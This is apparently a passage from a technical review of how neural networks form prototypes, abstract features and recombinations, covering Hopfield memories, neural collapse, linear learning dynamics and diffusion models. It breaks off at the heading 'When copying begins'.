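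Real categories come in levels. For example, boots are shoes, and shoes are clothing. Cowsik and Sriram (2026), in *Hierarchical Prototype Emergence in Modern Hopfield Models*, studied how a dense associative memory handles a family tree of patterns. They chose this kind of memory partly because its energy function is related to that of diffusion models, a family of image generators. The tree starts with a random root pattern, and every other pattern is a copy of its parent with each unit flipped with probability p. The network stores only the bottom level, and the paper examines whether the ancestors also become stable.

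In the illustrated case, the tree has seven levels below the root, n is 3 and p is 0.25. The outcome depends on K, the number of branches that meet at each pattern, including the one to its parent.

| Branches per pattern (K) | Stored examples | Sibling branches' vote, relative to the pattern's own branch | Stable patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 94,000 | 0.13 | only the deepest |
| 15 | 113 million | 0.41 | every level |
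| 60 | 2.5 trillion | 1.8 | only the root |

With 6 branches, the ancestors have too few examples, since a majority vote among an ancestor's five children is wrong at about 10% of the units. With 60 branches, the errors come from the examples below a pattern's siblings. At the units where a pattern differs from its parent (third column), the examples below the pattern push toward its own value, but those below its siblings push toward the parent's value. Each of the siblings' examples overlaps less with the pattern and so has less weight, but there are many more of them, and their total weight is (K − 2)(1 − 2p)²ⁿ⁻¹ times that of the pattern's own examples. When this ratio exceeds 1, the pattern turns into its parent, the parent into its own parent, and so on up to the root.

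At the root, the memory has over-generalised, keeping only what all the examples share. More data makes this worse unless the power n also rises. Cowsik and Sriram put the upper threshold at about (1 − 2p)^−(2n−1) branches, which is 32 here, with p = 1/4 and n = 3, and would be 128 with n = 4.

These figures come from formulas, not from simulations of a real network. "Stable" here means only that the energy needed to flip a unit exceeds the typical fluctuation in that energy, so some units could still flip. The formulas also hold only for very large networks. Taken literally, the condition for this tree requires well over two billion units, and the proof assumes an even n. The thresholds are therefore a better guide to the pattern of behaviour than to what would happen in a network of practical size.

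Cowsik and Sriram also tested the idea on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. They converted the pictures to black and white, stored them, and started the network from a single ankle boot while varying the power n and the number of pictures per class. With a high power or few pictures, the network stayed at that boot. As they lowered the power, it settled first on a typical boot, then on a typical shoe, and finally on a blank image, the equivalent of the root. Neither the typical boot nor the typical shoe was a stored picture. Near one boundary, the shoe had the raised front of a boot. The test is qualitative and follows a single starting picture, but the levels appear in the order the theory predicts.

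Some of this literature uses "prototype" differently. In *A Waddington landscape for prototype learning in generalized Hopfield networks*, Boukacem, Leary and colleagues (2023) used gradient descent to train a network's 100 memories on 200 handwritten digits, whereas Cowsik and Sriram had stored their pictures directly. With n = 3, each memory was a mixture of many different digits. With n = 30 and a suitable setting of the network's other main parameter, each memory looked like one clear digit and drew on very few training pictures. The paper describes this as a change from features to prototypes, although a memory that draws on very few pictures is close to an exemplar. Despite the different names, both studies found that fewer examples shape each memory as n rises.

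### Where the averaging happens

A majority vote at each pixel fails when the members of a category don't line up. On a five-by-five grid, for example, one category might be a horizontal bar in any row and the other a vertical bar in any column. Averaging all five bars in either category gives 0.2 at every pixel, so the two prototypes are identical, and rounding makes both blank. Cowsik and Sriram encountered a version of this problem when their prototypes became washed out and blurry on data with spatial symmetries, where the same object can appear in different positions.

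Suppose an earlier part of the network has one unit that responds to horizontal bars and another that responds to vertical bars, wherever they are. Every horizontal bar is then represented as (1, 0) and every vertical bar as (0, 1), so the average for each type is sharp. Averaging works well if an earlier stage has removed the irrelevant variation, which in this example is the bars' position.

Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, tested ResNet50, an image network trained to classify 1,000 kinds of object, on 1,000 new kinds, such as coatis and numbats. For each pair of new kinds, they averaged the network's late-layer representations of five photographs of each kind to form two prototypes. They then assigned each new photograph to the nearer prototype, without training the network further. This rule was right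 98.6% of the time, and 92.0% of the time with a single photograph of each kind, where chance is 50%. With five photographs, the same procedure scored about 66% on raw pixels and 56% on the representations of an untrained network.

Few-shot learning needs only a few examples of a new category, but it relies on all the earlier training. That training doesn't require category labels, since networks trained on unlabeled images also did well.

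The researchers derived a formula for the error. Picture the representations of each kind as a cloud, and let d be the distance between the centres of two clouds relative to their size, D the number of dimensions over which a cloud spreads, and m the number of examples. In the simplest case, where the clouds are equally large and neither spreads towards the other, the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to

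d² √(D m)

and the error is the area in the tail of a normal curve beyond that ratio. Quadrupling the number of examples doubles the ratio. If it rises from 1.5 to 3, the error drops from 7% to 0.1%. Spreading the same variation over more dimensions helps just as much, because an accidental difference in any one direction then matters less.

The full formula also explains why some errors are lopsided. When one cloud is larger than the other, a boundary learned from a few examples is biased, and the rule tends to misclassify members of the larger cloud. After one photograph of each flower, the rule recognised prairie gentians 87% of the time but plumbagos only 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing. This bias fades with more examples. However, a prototype records only the centre of a cloud, so if the clouds spread towards each other, some errors remain however many examples the learner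 sees, even where a straight boundary could separate the clouds completely.

Sorscher and colleagues applied the same rule to recordings from 168 neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of macaques, an area late in the visual pathway. With five examples of each of 64 synthetic objects, the rule was right 84% of the time. It was right 69% of the time with recordings from V4, an earlier area, and did little better than chance with raw pixels. So the monkeys' brains contain representations that a prototype rule could use, but the experiment doesn't establish that monkeys use one, because the researchers computed the averages themselves.

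### When the examples merge

Training can push a network further, until the examples of a class have almost the same representation. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied image classifiers that kept training after they had stopped making mistakes on the training images. The error measure can still fall at that stage, because the network can become more confident in its correct answers. Across seven image collections and three network designs, four things tended to happen together in the last layer before the answer:

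- The representations of each class converged on the class mean.
- The class means moved to equal distances from their common centre and equal angles from one another, as far apart as possible.
- The final weights for each class came to point in the same direction as its mean.
- The network's choice came to match a simple rule, which picks the class with the nearest mean.

In full neural collapse, a network maps all the training examples of a class to the same point. With three classes, the class means form an equilateral triangle, and with C classes the cosine of the angle between any two means is −1/(C − 1). A fully collapsed network is a prototype model, and its class averages aren't blurred because the points being averaged are identical.

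Complete collapse would make the last layer's features poorly suited to reuse. All pairs of classes would be equally far apart, so a cat would differ from a dog as much as from a lorry, and the last layer would no longer represent the fur that cats and dogs share. It would also lose the differences among dogs. This may explain a result in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022), where networks with more collapse had last-layer representations that were less useful for a new task.

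Papyan and colleagues suggested that collapse improves performance on new images, because the two increased together during training. Hui and colleagues found that collapse often occurs on the training images but not on new ones. They point out that new images could hardly all land on the mean of their correct class whatever the size of the training set, because a network could then learn a perfect classifier from ten pictures. They also note that networks can perform equally well without collapsing, for instance when they see each training example at most once.

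Even on training images, collapse is often incomplete. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports that in the original measurements, the ratio of variation within classes to variation between them ranged from about 0.0001 for handwritten digits to more than 1 for ImageNet, the hardest dataset. This fits Sorscher and colleagues' observation that ResNet50, trained on ImageNet, still placed related objects near each other.

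Theorists have proved that collapse is the best solution in some simplified models. But *CÆNL* (2026) cites later work in which some deep models are biased toward solutions with fewer dimensions, and another analysis in which collapse coexists with poor performance on new data. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) mapped which units are active together and found that the maps for a single class became more variable late in training, even as the representations converged.

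A network can also have a discrete code for its classes without collapsing. *The Sign Code* (2026) describes networks trained on photographs of house numbers, where the networks' activity mostly still varied more within classes than between them. The nearest-mean rule classified at most about 70% of new images correctly, well below the networks' own accuracy. Yet in networks that were wide and deep enough, the researchers could recover the class from the signs of the units' activity alone. This code represents whole classes, so being able to read "seven" from it doesn't mean that the network has separate parts for the strokes of a seven.

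### Whether the pieces can be recombined

The attractor models show that repetition and a threshold are enough to produce a prototype, but they don't establish whether a given trained network works this way. Researchers chose the energy function for these models, gave most of the networks two-valued units, and usually generated the examples from a known prototype. Most trained networks have no energy function that anyone wrote down in advance.

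Prototypes also have a limitation that better training wouldn't remove. The learner described earlier has seen blue circles, blue squares and red circles, but never a red square. If its memory has attractors only for those three combinations, it will settle into one of them when shown a red square. Attractors clean up noise by removing whatever is unusual, including new combinations.

In *Random Features Hopfield Networks generalize retrieval to previously unseen examples*, Kalaj, Lauditi and colleagues (2024) found that an ordinary Hopfield network can overcome this limitation if its examples are combinations of hidden random patterns, which they call features. To make each example, they picked a few features from a set, reversed some of them at random, and took a majority vote at each unit. The network stored only these mixtures, and in the main experiment it had 32,000 units.

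With few examples, each a mixture of hidden features, the network kept them as separate memories. With more examples, it lost those memories, and the hidden features became stable even though it had never stored them. With still more, the stored examples became stable again, and so did new mixtures of the same features. Kalaj and colleagues conclude that the network no longer relies on memories of particular examples at this stage, and that the learned features support all mixtures of up to a certain number of features. Larger mixtures require more examples.

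This is a simple form of compositional generalisation that needs neither gradient descent nor labels, but it has limits. The features were random patterns that combined by a fixed rule, whereas colour and shape affect an image in different ways. The network can recall a single feature only if it starts close to one, and from a random start it will probably end in an unrelated state. It also accepts every mixture of a suitable size, even those that could not occur.

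## Mathematical results on how concept directions form

The attractor networks of the previous section store examples by a fixed rule. Most trained networks learn by gradient descent instead, and usually nobody can work out in advance what they will have learned after a given number of steps. Linear networks are an exception because their units add up weighted inputs and pass on the sum unchanged, which makes the equations of learning simple enough to solve exactly. Stacking linear layers changes how a network learns, but it doesn't let it compute anything new, because multiplying by one set of weights and then by another is the same as multiplying once by their product.

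### Broad distinctions first

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019) studied a linear network with one hidden layer that receives an item and learns to output its properties. The items in their running example are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Suppose that all four grow, that the animals move and the plants have roots, and that each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals).

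Singular value decomposition, a standard technique of linear algebra, splits such a table into separate distinctions and gives each a strength. The pattern shared by all four items has a strength of 2.65. The distinction between animals and plants has a strength of 1.73, and the canary-salmon and oak-rose distinctions each have a strength of 1. Broad distinctions are stronger here because more items and properties vary with them.

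If the weights start small and the inputs are uncorrelated, the network learns each distinction independently of the others. Let s be a distinction's strength, a₀ the small amount of it present at the start, and τ a constant that depends on the learning rate. The amount learned by time t is

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

This curve is S-shaped because two layers learn the distinction together. Gradient descent changes each layer's weights in proportion to the remaining error and to the other layer's weights. At first both sets of weights are tiny, so they change slowly even though the error is large. As the weights grow, each layer speeds up the other's learning until little error remains. The growth rate is 2a(s − a)/τ, which is close to zero at both ends of the curve.

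Suppose every distinction starts at a value of 0.0001. At time 2.8τ, the network has learned half of the animal–plant distinction but only 3% of the canary–salmon distinction. At 4.6τ, it has learned half of the canary–salmon distinction and over 99% of the animal–plant one. Smaller starting values make these steps sharper. A single-layer network learns all the distinctions at about the same time, because it closes the same fraction of every gap per unit of time.

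Between steps, the network makes errors that nothing in its training data supports. When it has learned only what the four items share, its output for "a salmon can fly" is ¼, because one item in four flies. Once it has learned to tell animals from plants, the output rises to ½, the average for the two animals. It drops to 0 only when the network separates the canary from the salmon. Saxe and colleagues compare this to children who believe that worms have bones, which they can't have learned from experience.

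Some categories are too weak to be learned at all. Suppose that K of N items belong to a category, and that k of n properties mark it. Each of these properties occurs with probability p in members and q elsewhere. In a large dataset, the network picks out the category only if

[(p − q)² / q(1 − q)] × Kk / √(Nn) > 1

With p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, the first factor is 1. A category of 40 items and 40 properties hidden among 1,000 items and 1,600 properties then gives a value of 1.26, so the network learns it. With 30 items and 30 properties, the value is 0.71 and the network doesn't learn the category. The network learns both which items form a category and which properties matter for it, without anyone sorting the items first.

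### One direction in every context

The abstraction score introduced earlier is the cosine of the angle between a property's directions in two contexts. For shape, when the contexts are red and blue, the two directions are u(red), the step from the average red circle to the average red square, and u(blue), the step from the average blue circle to the average blue square.

The score comes from neuroscience, where researchers call it the parallelism score. Bernardi and colleagues (2020) used it in *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex* to study two brain regions important for memory and planning. In *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks*, Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2025) report that experiments have found abstract representations in several brain areas and species. Often, nearly every neuron contributes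 a little to the direction for nearly every property.

The score matters because it predicts whether a classifier trained on red things will work on blue ones. Such a classifier measures how far a representation lies along u(red). When it meets blue things, it picks up only the part of u(blue) that points the same way, which is the length of u(blue) times the score. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derive the approximate error rate

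P(error) ≈ Φ(−score × |u(blue)| / 2σ)

where σ is the spread of blue examples along the classifier's direction and Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve that lies below z. If the averages for blue squares and blue circles are four spreads apart, a score of 1 gives 2% errors, a score of 0.5 gives 16%, and a score of 0 gives 50%, which is guessing. With a negative score the classifier does worse than guessing, because the shape direction has partly reversed.

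The formula assumes that the classifier's dividing line has been moved to the midpoint between blue squares and blue circles. If changing the colour also shifts squares and circles along the shape direction, the original line can misclassify them even when the score is 1. A network that scores 0 can still contain enough information about shape for a classifier trained on both colours to separate squares from circles perfectly.

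To see what lowers the score, write shape as s = +1 for squares and −1 for circles, and colour as c = +1 for red and −1 for blue. The average representation of any combination is then

M + sS + cC + scI

where M is the overall average, S is the effect of shape, C is the effect of colour, and I is their interaction, the part that depends on the particular combination. The shape direction is 2(S + I) among red things and 2(S − I) among blue ones. If S and I are at right angles, the score is

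(1 − ν) / (1 + ν), where ν = |I|² / |S|²

For example, if S is (2, 0) and I is (0, 1), the two shape directions are (4, 2) and (4, −2). The ratio ν is 0.25 and the score is 0.6. Yang and colleagues treat S as signal and I as noise, so ν is a noise-to-signal ratio. The noise here measures how much the effect of shape depends on colour, so it isn't random.

### A law for the final score

Yang and colleagues worked out how the ratio in a linear network's inputs and the ratio in its targets (the outputs it should learn to produce) determine the ratio in its hidden layer. They assumed that the readout, the last set of weights, is always at the best setting for the current representation, given a penalty on large readout weights.

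The shape part and the interaction part then grow separately. Let λ be the squared size of one part, and let b be its strength in the inputs times its strength in the targets. In suitable units,

dλ/dt = 2bλ / (1 + λ)²

While λ is small, the part grows exponentially at a rate of 2b. When λ is large, the rate is close to 2b/λ, and λ approaches 2√(bt). It never stops growing, because nothing penalises the first layer's weights, but the ratio between the two parts settles down. The interaction part divided by the shape part approaches the square root of the ratio of their values of b. The final score is therefore

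(1 − r) / (1 + r), where r = √(ν of the inputs × ν of the targets)

If the ratio is 0.25 in the inputs and 0.04 in the targets, r is 0.1 and the hidden layer's final score is 0.82. This is between the inputs' score of 0.6 and the targets' score of 0.92.

If either ratio is 0, the final score is 1. The targets have a ratio of 0 when shape and colour are two separate answers. They have a ratio of 1 when each of the four combinations has its own name, because the target for a red square is then no more like the one for a blue square than the one for a blue circle. With these separately named targets and the same inputs as before, r would be 0.5 and the final score 0.33, so training would make the representation less abstract than the raw inputs. In this model, whether a network learns "red" and "square" or "red-square" depends heavily on what it has to report.

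#### Starting scale

The size of the starting weights doesn't affect the final score, but it strongly affects how the score changes during training. During the exponential phase, the stronger part grows much larger than the other. If the stronger part is shape, the score rises above its final value and later falls back. Smaller starting weights prolong this phase. In the example above, suppose the hidden layer starts with the same score as the inputs, 0.6. If the shape part starts at λ = 0.01, the score peaks at 0.999 before it falls towards 0.82. If it starts at 1, the peak is 0.93, and if it starts at 100, the score barely exceeds its final value.

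The score stays near 1 for longer as the starting weights shrink, and there is no upper limit on this time. A network with small enough starting weights can therefore look perfectly abstract throughout training, even though its score would eventually fall if training continued.

#### Depth

In a network with L hidden layers whose weights grow in step, the ratio in the last hidden layer approaches

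(ν of the inputs)^(1/(L+1)) × (ν of the targets)^(L/(L+1))

Extra layers bring the representation closer to the targets and further from the inputs. In the running example, the final score is 0.82 with one hidden layer, 0.86 with two and 0.90 with five, and it can't exceed the targets' score of 0.92. Within a single network, the ratio changes by the same factor from each layer to the next. Depth improves the score only if the targets are more abstract than the inputs, and lowers it if they are less abstract.

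#### Nonlinearity

The nonlinear functions in most real networks can create an interaction where there was none. Suppose a unit adds 1 for a square and subtracts 1 for a circle, and adds 1 for red and subtracts 1 for blue. Its sums are 2 for a red square, 0 for a red circle, 0 for a blue square and −2 for a blue circle. Changing the shape changes the sum by 2 in either colour. ReLU then changes negative sums to zero, so the outputs are 2, 0, 0 and 0, and shape affects the output only for red things.

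Yang and colleagues prove a general version of this for very wide networks with one hidden layer. ReLU and erf, a smooth S-shaped function, cannot raise a positive score and generally lower it. The two functions also affect learning differently. With erf, the final score stays close to the linear law under suitable settings. With ReLU, it depends more on the inputs and less on the targets. Separate answers for shape and colour are then no longer enough for a score of 1 (measured before ReLU is applied). The interaction in the inputs must also be no stronger than the shape part. If the interaction is much stronger, the score approaches −1.

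### Tests on trained networks and monkeys

Yang and colleagues first tested these predictions on small image networks trained on computer-drawn red and blue cubes and spheres. As predicted, the highest score during training was lower with larger starting weights, and the final score was higher in deeper networks. In another network of this kind, the score peaked and then levelled off well below 1, but some shortfall was to be expected because the researchers had built an interaction into the targets.

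Two tests on large pretrained networks concern only the effect of nonlinearity. In DINOv3, an image network with 24 layers, the researchers replaced the nonlinear function in one layer with the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The shape score in that layer's output rose or stayed the same, whichever layer they chose. In the unmodified network, the score also tended to rise from layer to layer.

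The experiment on Gemma 4, an open language model from Google, covered 18 translation directions, such as the step from an English word to its Spanish equivalent. Each direction had 80 word pairs, and its score was the average cosine between the steps for different pairs. Removing the nonlinearity from the last block raised the score for all 18 directions, but only slightly, from an average of 0.207 to 0.242. Classifiers were also trained on half of the pairs to tell the two languages apart, then tested on the other half. Removing the nonlinearity raised their average accuracy slightly, from 94.4% to 95.3%, and lowered it for only one direction, French to Spanish.

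A classifier can be right 94% of the time even when the score is only 0.2, because the score compares single word pairs, and each pair's step includes much that is specific to those two words. Averaging many steps cancels much of this. If all the steps were equally long and had a cosine of 0.207 with one another, the average of 40 would have a cosine of 0.43 with a new one. So a direction that is weak in each example can be clear across many, which gives some support to the claim that language models encode concepts as directions.

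Yang and colleagues tested how abstraction differs with depth, using public recordings from two macaque monkeys. The recordings came from visual area V4 and the inferotemporal cortex, which comes later in the visual pathway. They arranged four categories in a square: boats (artificial, no limbs), tables (artificial, with limbs), fruits (natural, no limbs) and animals (natural, with limbs). The abstraction scores for both "has limbs" and "is natural" were about 0.68 higher in the later area, even when they compared equal numbers of recording sites.

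The researchers trained classifiers for limbs on natural things and tested them on artificial ones, and also did the reverse. These classifiers were right 60% of the time in the later area and 37% in V4. For naturalness, the figures were 66% and 39%. The formula gives results below 50% when the score is negative. Accuracy was much higher in the later area than in V4, but 60% is still poor. The four categories also differ in many ways other than limbs and naturalness, and one of the monkeys contributed only 18 sites in V4.

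All these tests check whether a score goes up or down. Only simulations of the simplified networks have tested the exact values that the law for the final score predicts.

### What the best possible network looks like

Wang and colleagues study the hidden layer at a global minimum, a setting of the weights that no other setting improves on, rather than the course of training. Their main result concerns ReLU networks with one hidden layer, small penalties on all the weights, and any number of two-valued properties. The targets are the properties themselves, and every combination occurs equally often. They prove that the score is exactly 1 at every global minimum, as long as the hidden layer has at least two units per property and the inputs meet a condition described below.

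The proof describes each hidden unit by its responses to all the training examples, instead of by its weights. If any mixture of such units is allowed, the problem becomes convex, so every minimum is global. This makes it possible to solve for the best mixture, in which the similarities between hidden representations match those between the targets, apart from a constant and a scale factor.

At the minimum, the units fall into groups that work like switches. With shape and colour there are four groups, which respond to red, blue, square and circle. With one unit in each group, the representations look like this:

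| Input | Red unit | Blue unit | Square unit | Circle unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red circle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue square | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The step from circle to square is (0, 0, 1, −1) in both colours. This is the clearest case so far of a network that forms discrete, reusable features. The researchers didn't build the features in, but they did supply a separate label for each one.

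All the examples of a combination of properties, such as red and square, merge into one point, as in neural collapse. But the points for different combinations aren't equally far apart. For example, red squares stay closer to red circles than to blue circles. So merging the examples doesn't have to destroy reusable features if the labels describe properties instead of whole classes.

The proof requires that input variation unrelated to the targets be no stronger, in any direction, than the variation related to them. Inputs in which no picture resembles any other barely meet this condition. When the condition fails, the two kinds of variation compete for the hidden layer and the proof no longer applies. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that a ReLU network with separate answers for shape and colour reaches 1 only if the interaction in its inputs is no stronger than the shape part.

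### Why scores level off below 1

The theorem is consistent with the lower scores that researchers see in practice, because ordinary training departs from its conditions. Gradient descent may stop before it reaches a global minimum, or settle somewhere else. The targets may also contain interactions. For example, a language model learns to predict the next word, which often depends on a combination of properties. In a ReLU network, strong interactions in the inputs can keep the score low even when the targets have none. Scores are also generally lower when measured after the nonlinear function than before it.

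A lower score can reflect what the task requires. If red means "ripe" for a strawberry but "stop" for a traffic light, a network that has to predict both needs to represent the combination of colour and object as well as the colour itself.

Yang and colleagues' exact results also depend on strong assumptions. They require two properties with two values each, and the same number of examples for every combination. Swapping "square" and "circle" throughout must leave the similarities between examples unchanged, and so must swapping the colours. This symmetry allows the shape and interaction parts to grow separately. The assumptions exclude graded properties and properties that tend to occur together, such as feathers and wings.

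The researchers tested the assumption that the readout is always optimal by comparing the simplified network with one trained in the ordinary way, with both layers learning at the same rate. The two networks' scores differed early in training, when the simplified network's score peaked, but ended up close together. The predictions about the peak are therefore less reliable than those about the final score.

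Both theories also assume that the network has seen every combination. When a classifier trained on red things works on blue ones, the blue things are new only to the classifier. The network that produced the representations has already learned from blue squares and blue circles. A score of 1 would help a network represent a red square it had never seen, but neither theory proves that training without red squares would produce that score.

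## Averaging, copying and recombining in image generators

Image generators allow a more direct test of recombination, because anyone can compare their pictures with the ones they learned from. Many are diffusion models, networks that learn to remove noise from pictures. Their pictures are sharp and often new, even though their training penalises squared error, which ought to make them average their examples.

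### Why squared error produces blur

Suppose a network receives an input and has to give a single guess c for an unknown number y. Let m be the conditional mean, the average of y over all the cases with that same input. If we write y − c as (y − m) + (m − c), the expected squared error for that input is

E[(y − c)²] = E[(y − m)²] + 2(m − c) E[y − m] + (m − c)²

The middle term is zero because deviations from a mean average out to zero. The first term doesn't depend on c, so the error is smallest when c = m. The same argument applies to each pixel of a picture.

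Researchers trained many early video predictors this way and got blurred frames. Suppose a white dot on a black background is equally likely to move one pixel left or one pixel right. The guess with the least squared error shows two grey dots, each at half brightness, a frame that never occurs. Galton's plate would produce the same double exposure. An edge that could move in many ways becomes a smear, and better training only brings the network closer to the average of the possible frames.

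### How repeated averages become sharp

To train a diffusion model, researchers add random noise of a known strength to a picture and have the network estimate the clean picture. They repeat this with many pictures and noise strengths. Because training minimizes squared error, the ideal estimate is again a conditional mean, the average of all the clean pictures that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by how likely each is to be the original.

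To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and estimates the clean picture. It moves part of the way towards that estimate, which leaves a slightly less noisy picture, and then makes a new estimate from that picture. It repeats this many times, often hundreds.

The first estimate is a blur because pure noise could have come from almost any picture. Each step rules out some possibilities, so later estimates average over fewer and more similar pictures. The earlier example, in which half the observations are −1 and half are +1, shows this. If the current value is x and the noise has strength σ, the conditional mean is tanh(x/σ²), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Suppose generation starts at x = 2 with σ = 3, and each step halves the noise by moving x halfway towards the estimate.

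| Noise strength | Current value | Estimated clean value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.00 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 | 1.11 | 0.46 |
| 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 0.375 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

Further steps bring the value to 1. Starting at −2 would have led to −1 instead. Every estimate is an average, but the random starting point steers the process towards one of the two real values. A network that had to produce its estimate in a single step would output 0.

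### Why a perfect denoiser copies

The conditional mean can be written out exactly when the only possible clean pictures are the training images x₁, x₂ and so on. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, give the formula. Leaving out a rescaling that most models use, it is

estimate = Σ wᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ is proportional to exp(−|x − xᵢ|² / 2σ²)

and the weights add up to 1. This closely resembles the exemplar model of human categorisation.

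Suppose the current picture is at squared distances of 10 and 12 from two training images. When σ is 3, the weights are 0.53 and 0.47, so the estimate is a blend of the two. When σ is 0.5, they are 0.98 and 0.02. Moving towards the nearer image widens the difference between the squared distances, which increases that image's weight at the next step. As the noise vanishes, one training image gets all the weight and the process ends at that image.

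A diffusion model that fully achieved its training objective would only reproduce its training images. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) contrast this with classifiers, which can fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new pictures. A diffusion model can produce original pictures only because it falls short of its objective, and it is hard to explain why it falls short in such a useful way.

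The perfect denoiser is also a kind of associative memory. If all the training images have the same sum of squared pixel values, each image's weight is proportional to exp(x · xᵢ / σ²), where x · xᵢ is its overlap with the current picture. The dense associative memory described earlier raises the overlap to a power instead. Reducing the noise level σ has a similar effect to increasing that power.

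Some of the novelty in generated images may come from attractors that match no single training example. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Pham and colleagues in which densely clustered training points produce such attractors, much as prototypes form in Hopfield networks. But these accounts have had limited success in predicting which picture a trained model will produce from a given starting point.

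### Mosaics of patches

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025), first published in December 2024, does make such predictions for convolutional networks. These networks use the same small filters everywhere, which restricts them in two ways. The estimate for a pixel depends only on a patch around it, and the network treats every position alike. The theory replaces the trained network with the denoiser that has the least squared error under these restrictions.

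| Restrictions | What the denoiser can produce |
|---|---|
| None | Training images |
| Same treatment of every position | Training images, shifted as a whole |
| Local patches only | Mosaics of patches from different training images, each in its original position |
| Both | Mosaics of patches from any position in any training image |

The formula for the last case is the same as before, except that it compares patches instead of whole images. To estimate a pixel, the denoiser compares the patch around it with every patch in the training set and averages their central pixels, giving most weight to the best matches. Distant parts of the picture can match different training images, but neighbouring patches overlap, so they have to be reasonably consistent. Kamb and Ganguli prove that if the process converges, every pixel equals the central pixel of the training patch that best matches its surroundings.

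In the simplest example, the training set contains one all-black and one all-white picture, and the patches are three pixels by three. The theorem then requires every pixel to have the majority colour of its own patch. Horizontal stripes satisfy this rule if each is at least two pixels thick. Two training images therefore allow about 4.9 million striped patterns in a picture 32 pixels high whose top edge joins its bottom edge.

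The researchers compared the theory with trained networks by giving both the same starting noise. They set the theory's patch size by measuring it in the networks, where it shrank as generation went on. They also allowed for the picture's border, which gives nearby pixels some information about their position. The median r², roughly the share of the variation in pixel values that the theory accounts for, was between 0.94 and 0.96 for the best-predicted type of network on each of four collections of small pictures (digits, clothing, everyday objects and faces). The fit is impressive for a theory that involves no training, although the networks were small and simple.

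The theory also reproduces the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs and tops with three arms. Late in generation, each pixel's estimate depends on a patch less than about five pixels wide, so two distant parts of the picture can each develop into a leg regardless of how many legs there already are.

Faces were a partial exception. One type of network processed a large enough area of the picture to determine where each pixel was, and the version of the theory that keeps patches in their original positions predicted its output better. This makes sense for portraits, where eyes and mouths usually appear in the same places.

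### What local patches leave out

Many image generators also use attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence one another directly. Kamb and Ganguli tested their theory, without changing it, on an existing network with attention. Over 100 pictures, their theory had a median r² of 0.77, against 0.48 for the perfect denoiser that can only copy. The copying theory is known to be wrong and still scores 0.48, so 0.77 is weaker evidence for their theory than it may seem.

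In the largest group of pictures, the network seemed to form a coherent object from the predicted mosaic, often by smoothing the background and sharpening the object. In others, it produced a coherent object that looked little like the prediction. The theory does not explain this added coherence.

A follow-up extends the theory to networks with attention, though patches describe what these networks learn early in training better than what they learn later. Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, found median r² values of about 0.85 to 0.93 between the theory and these networks, including diffusion transformers, which use attention throughout. The agreement peaked after roughly 10 to 30 passes through the data and then slowly declined.

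The follow-up also explains how large a patch can be before the denoiser starts to copy. Picking out one image from 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits of information. If a noisy patch carries more information than this about the original image, one training image gets nearly all the weight and the denoiser copies it; otherwise, many images contribute. Doubling the training set raises the limit by only one bit.

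Noise reduces the information in a patch, so large patches are safe early in generation and only small ones are safe later. This offers a reason why patches shrink, which the earlier paper had only measured. In one test, the denoiser did best with patches 7 pixels wide. At 15 pixels, it restored a training image perfectly but did badly on a new one. The exact boundary holds only in the limit of large datasets and large patches, and the theory leaves out other restrictions that a network's design or training might impose.

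### Rules learned from local to global

Real pictures have structure at several scales. Edges form eyes, for example, and eyes form part of faces. *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained* (Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues, 2025) studied how networks learn such structure from strings of symbols generated by an artificial grammar. Each hidden symbol at the top expands into a short group of symbols, each of those expands again, and so on down to the visible string. Each symbol can expand in m equally likely ways, called synonyms.

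The networks learned the lowest rules first and the higher ones only with more data. The researchers attribute this order to synonyms occurring in the same surroundings. If two pairs of symbols keep appearing next to the same neighbours, a network can treat them as interchangeable and use the resulting group as a unit for finding the next level of rules. The number of examples needed for level ℓ grows as m^(ℓ+1), where m is the number of synonyms, so with four synonyms each level takes about four times as many examples as the one below.

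This number is small compared with the number of possibilities. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues used a grammar with six symbols, four levels and four synonyms, which allows about 6.4 billion different strings. After training on 20,000 of them, their networks could produce valid strings that were not in the training data.

A network trained on an intermediate amount of data follows the local rules but breaks the global ones. Favero and colleagues report the same pattern in models trained on photographs and on web text, whose output stayed coherent over longer distances as training time or data increased. This could also explain three-legged trousers, since a network may learn what a leg looks like before it learns how many legs trousers have.

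The grammar experiment also gives some evidence of abstraction. With more data, the networks' internal representations stopped depending on which synonym appeared, first at low levels and then at higher ones. The networks had begun to represent the hidden symbol instead of the particular synonym. But the conditions were favourable, because the data was built from discrete hidden symbols and the networks had one block of layers for each level of the grammar.

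### When copying begins

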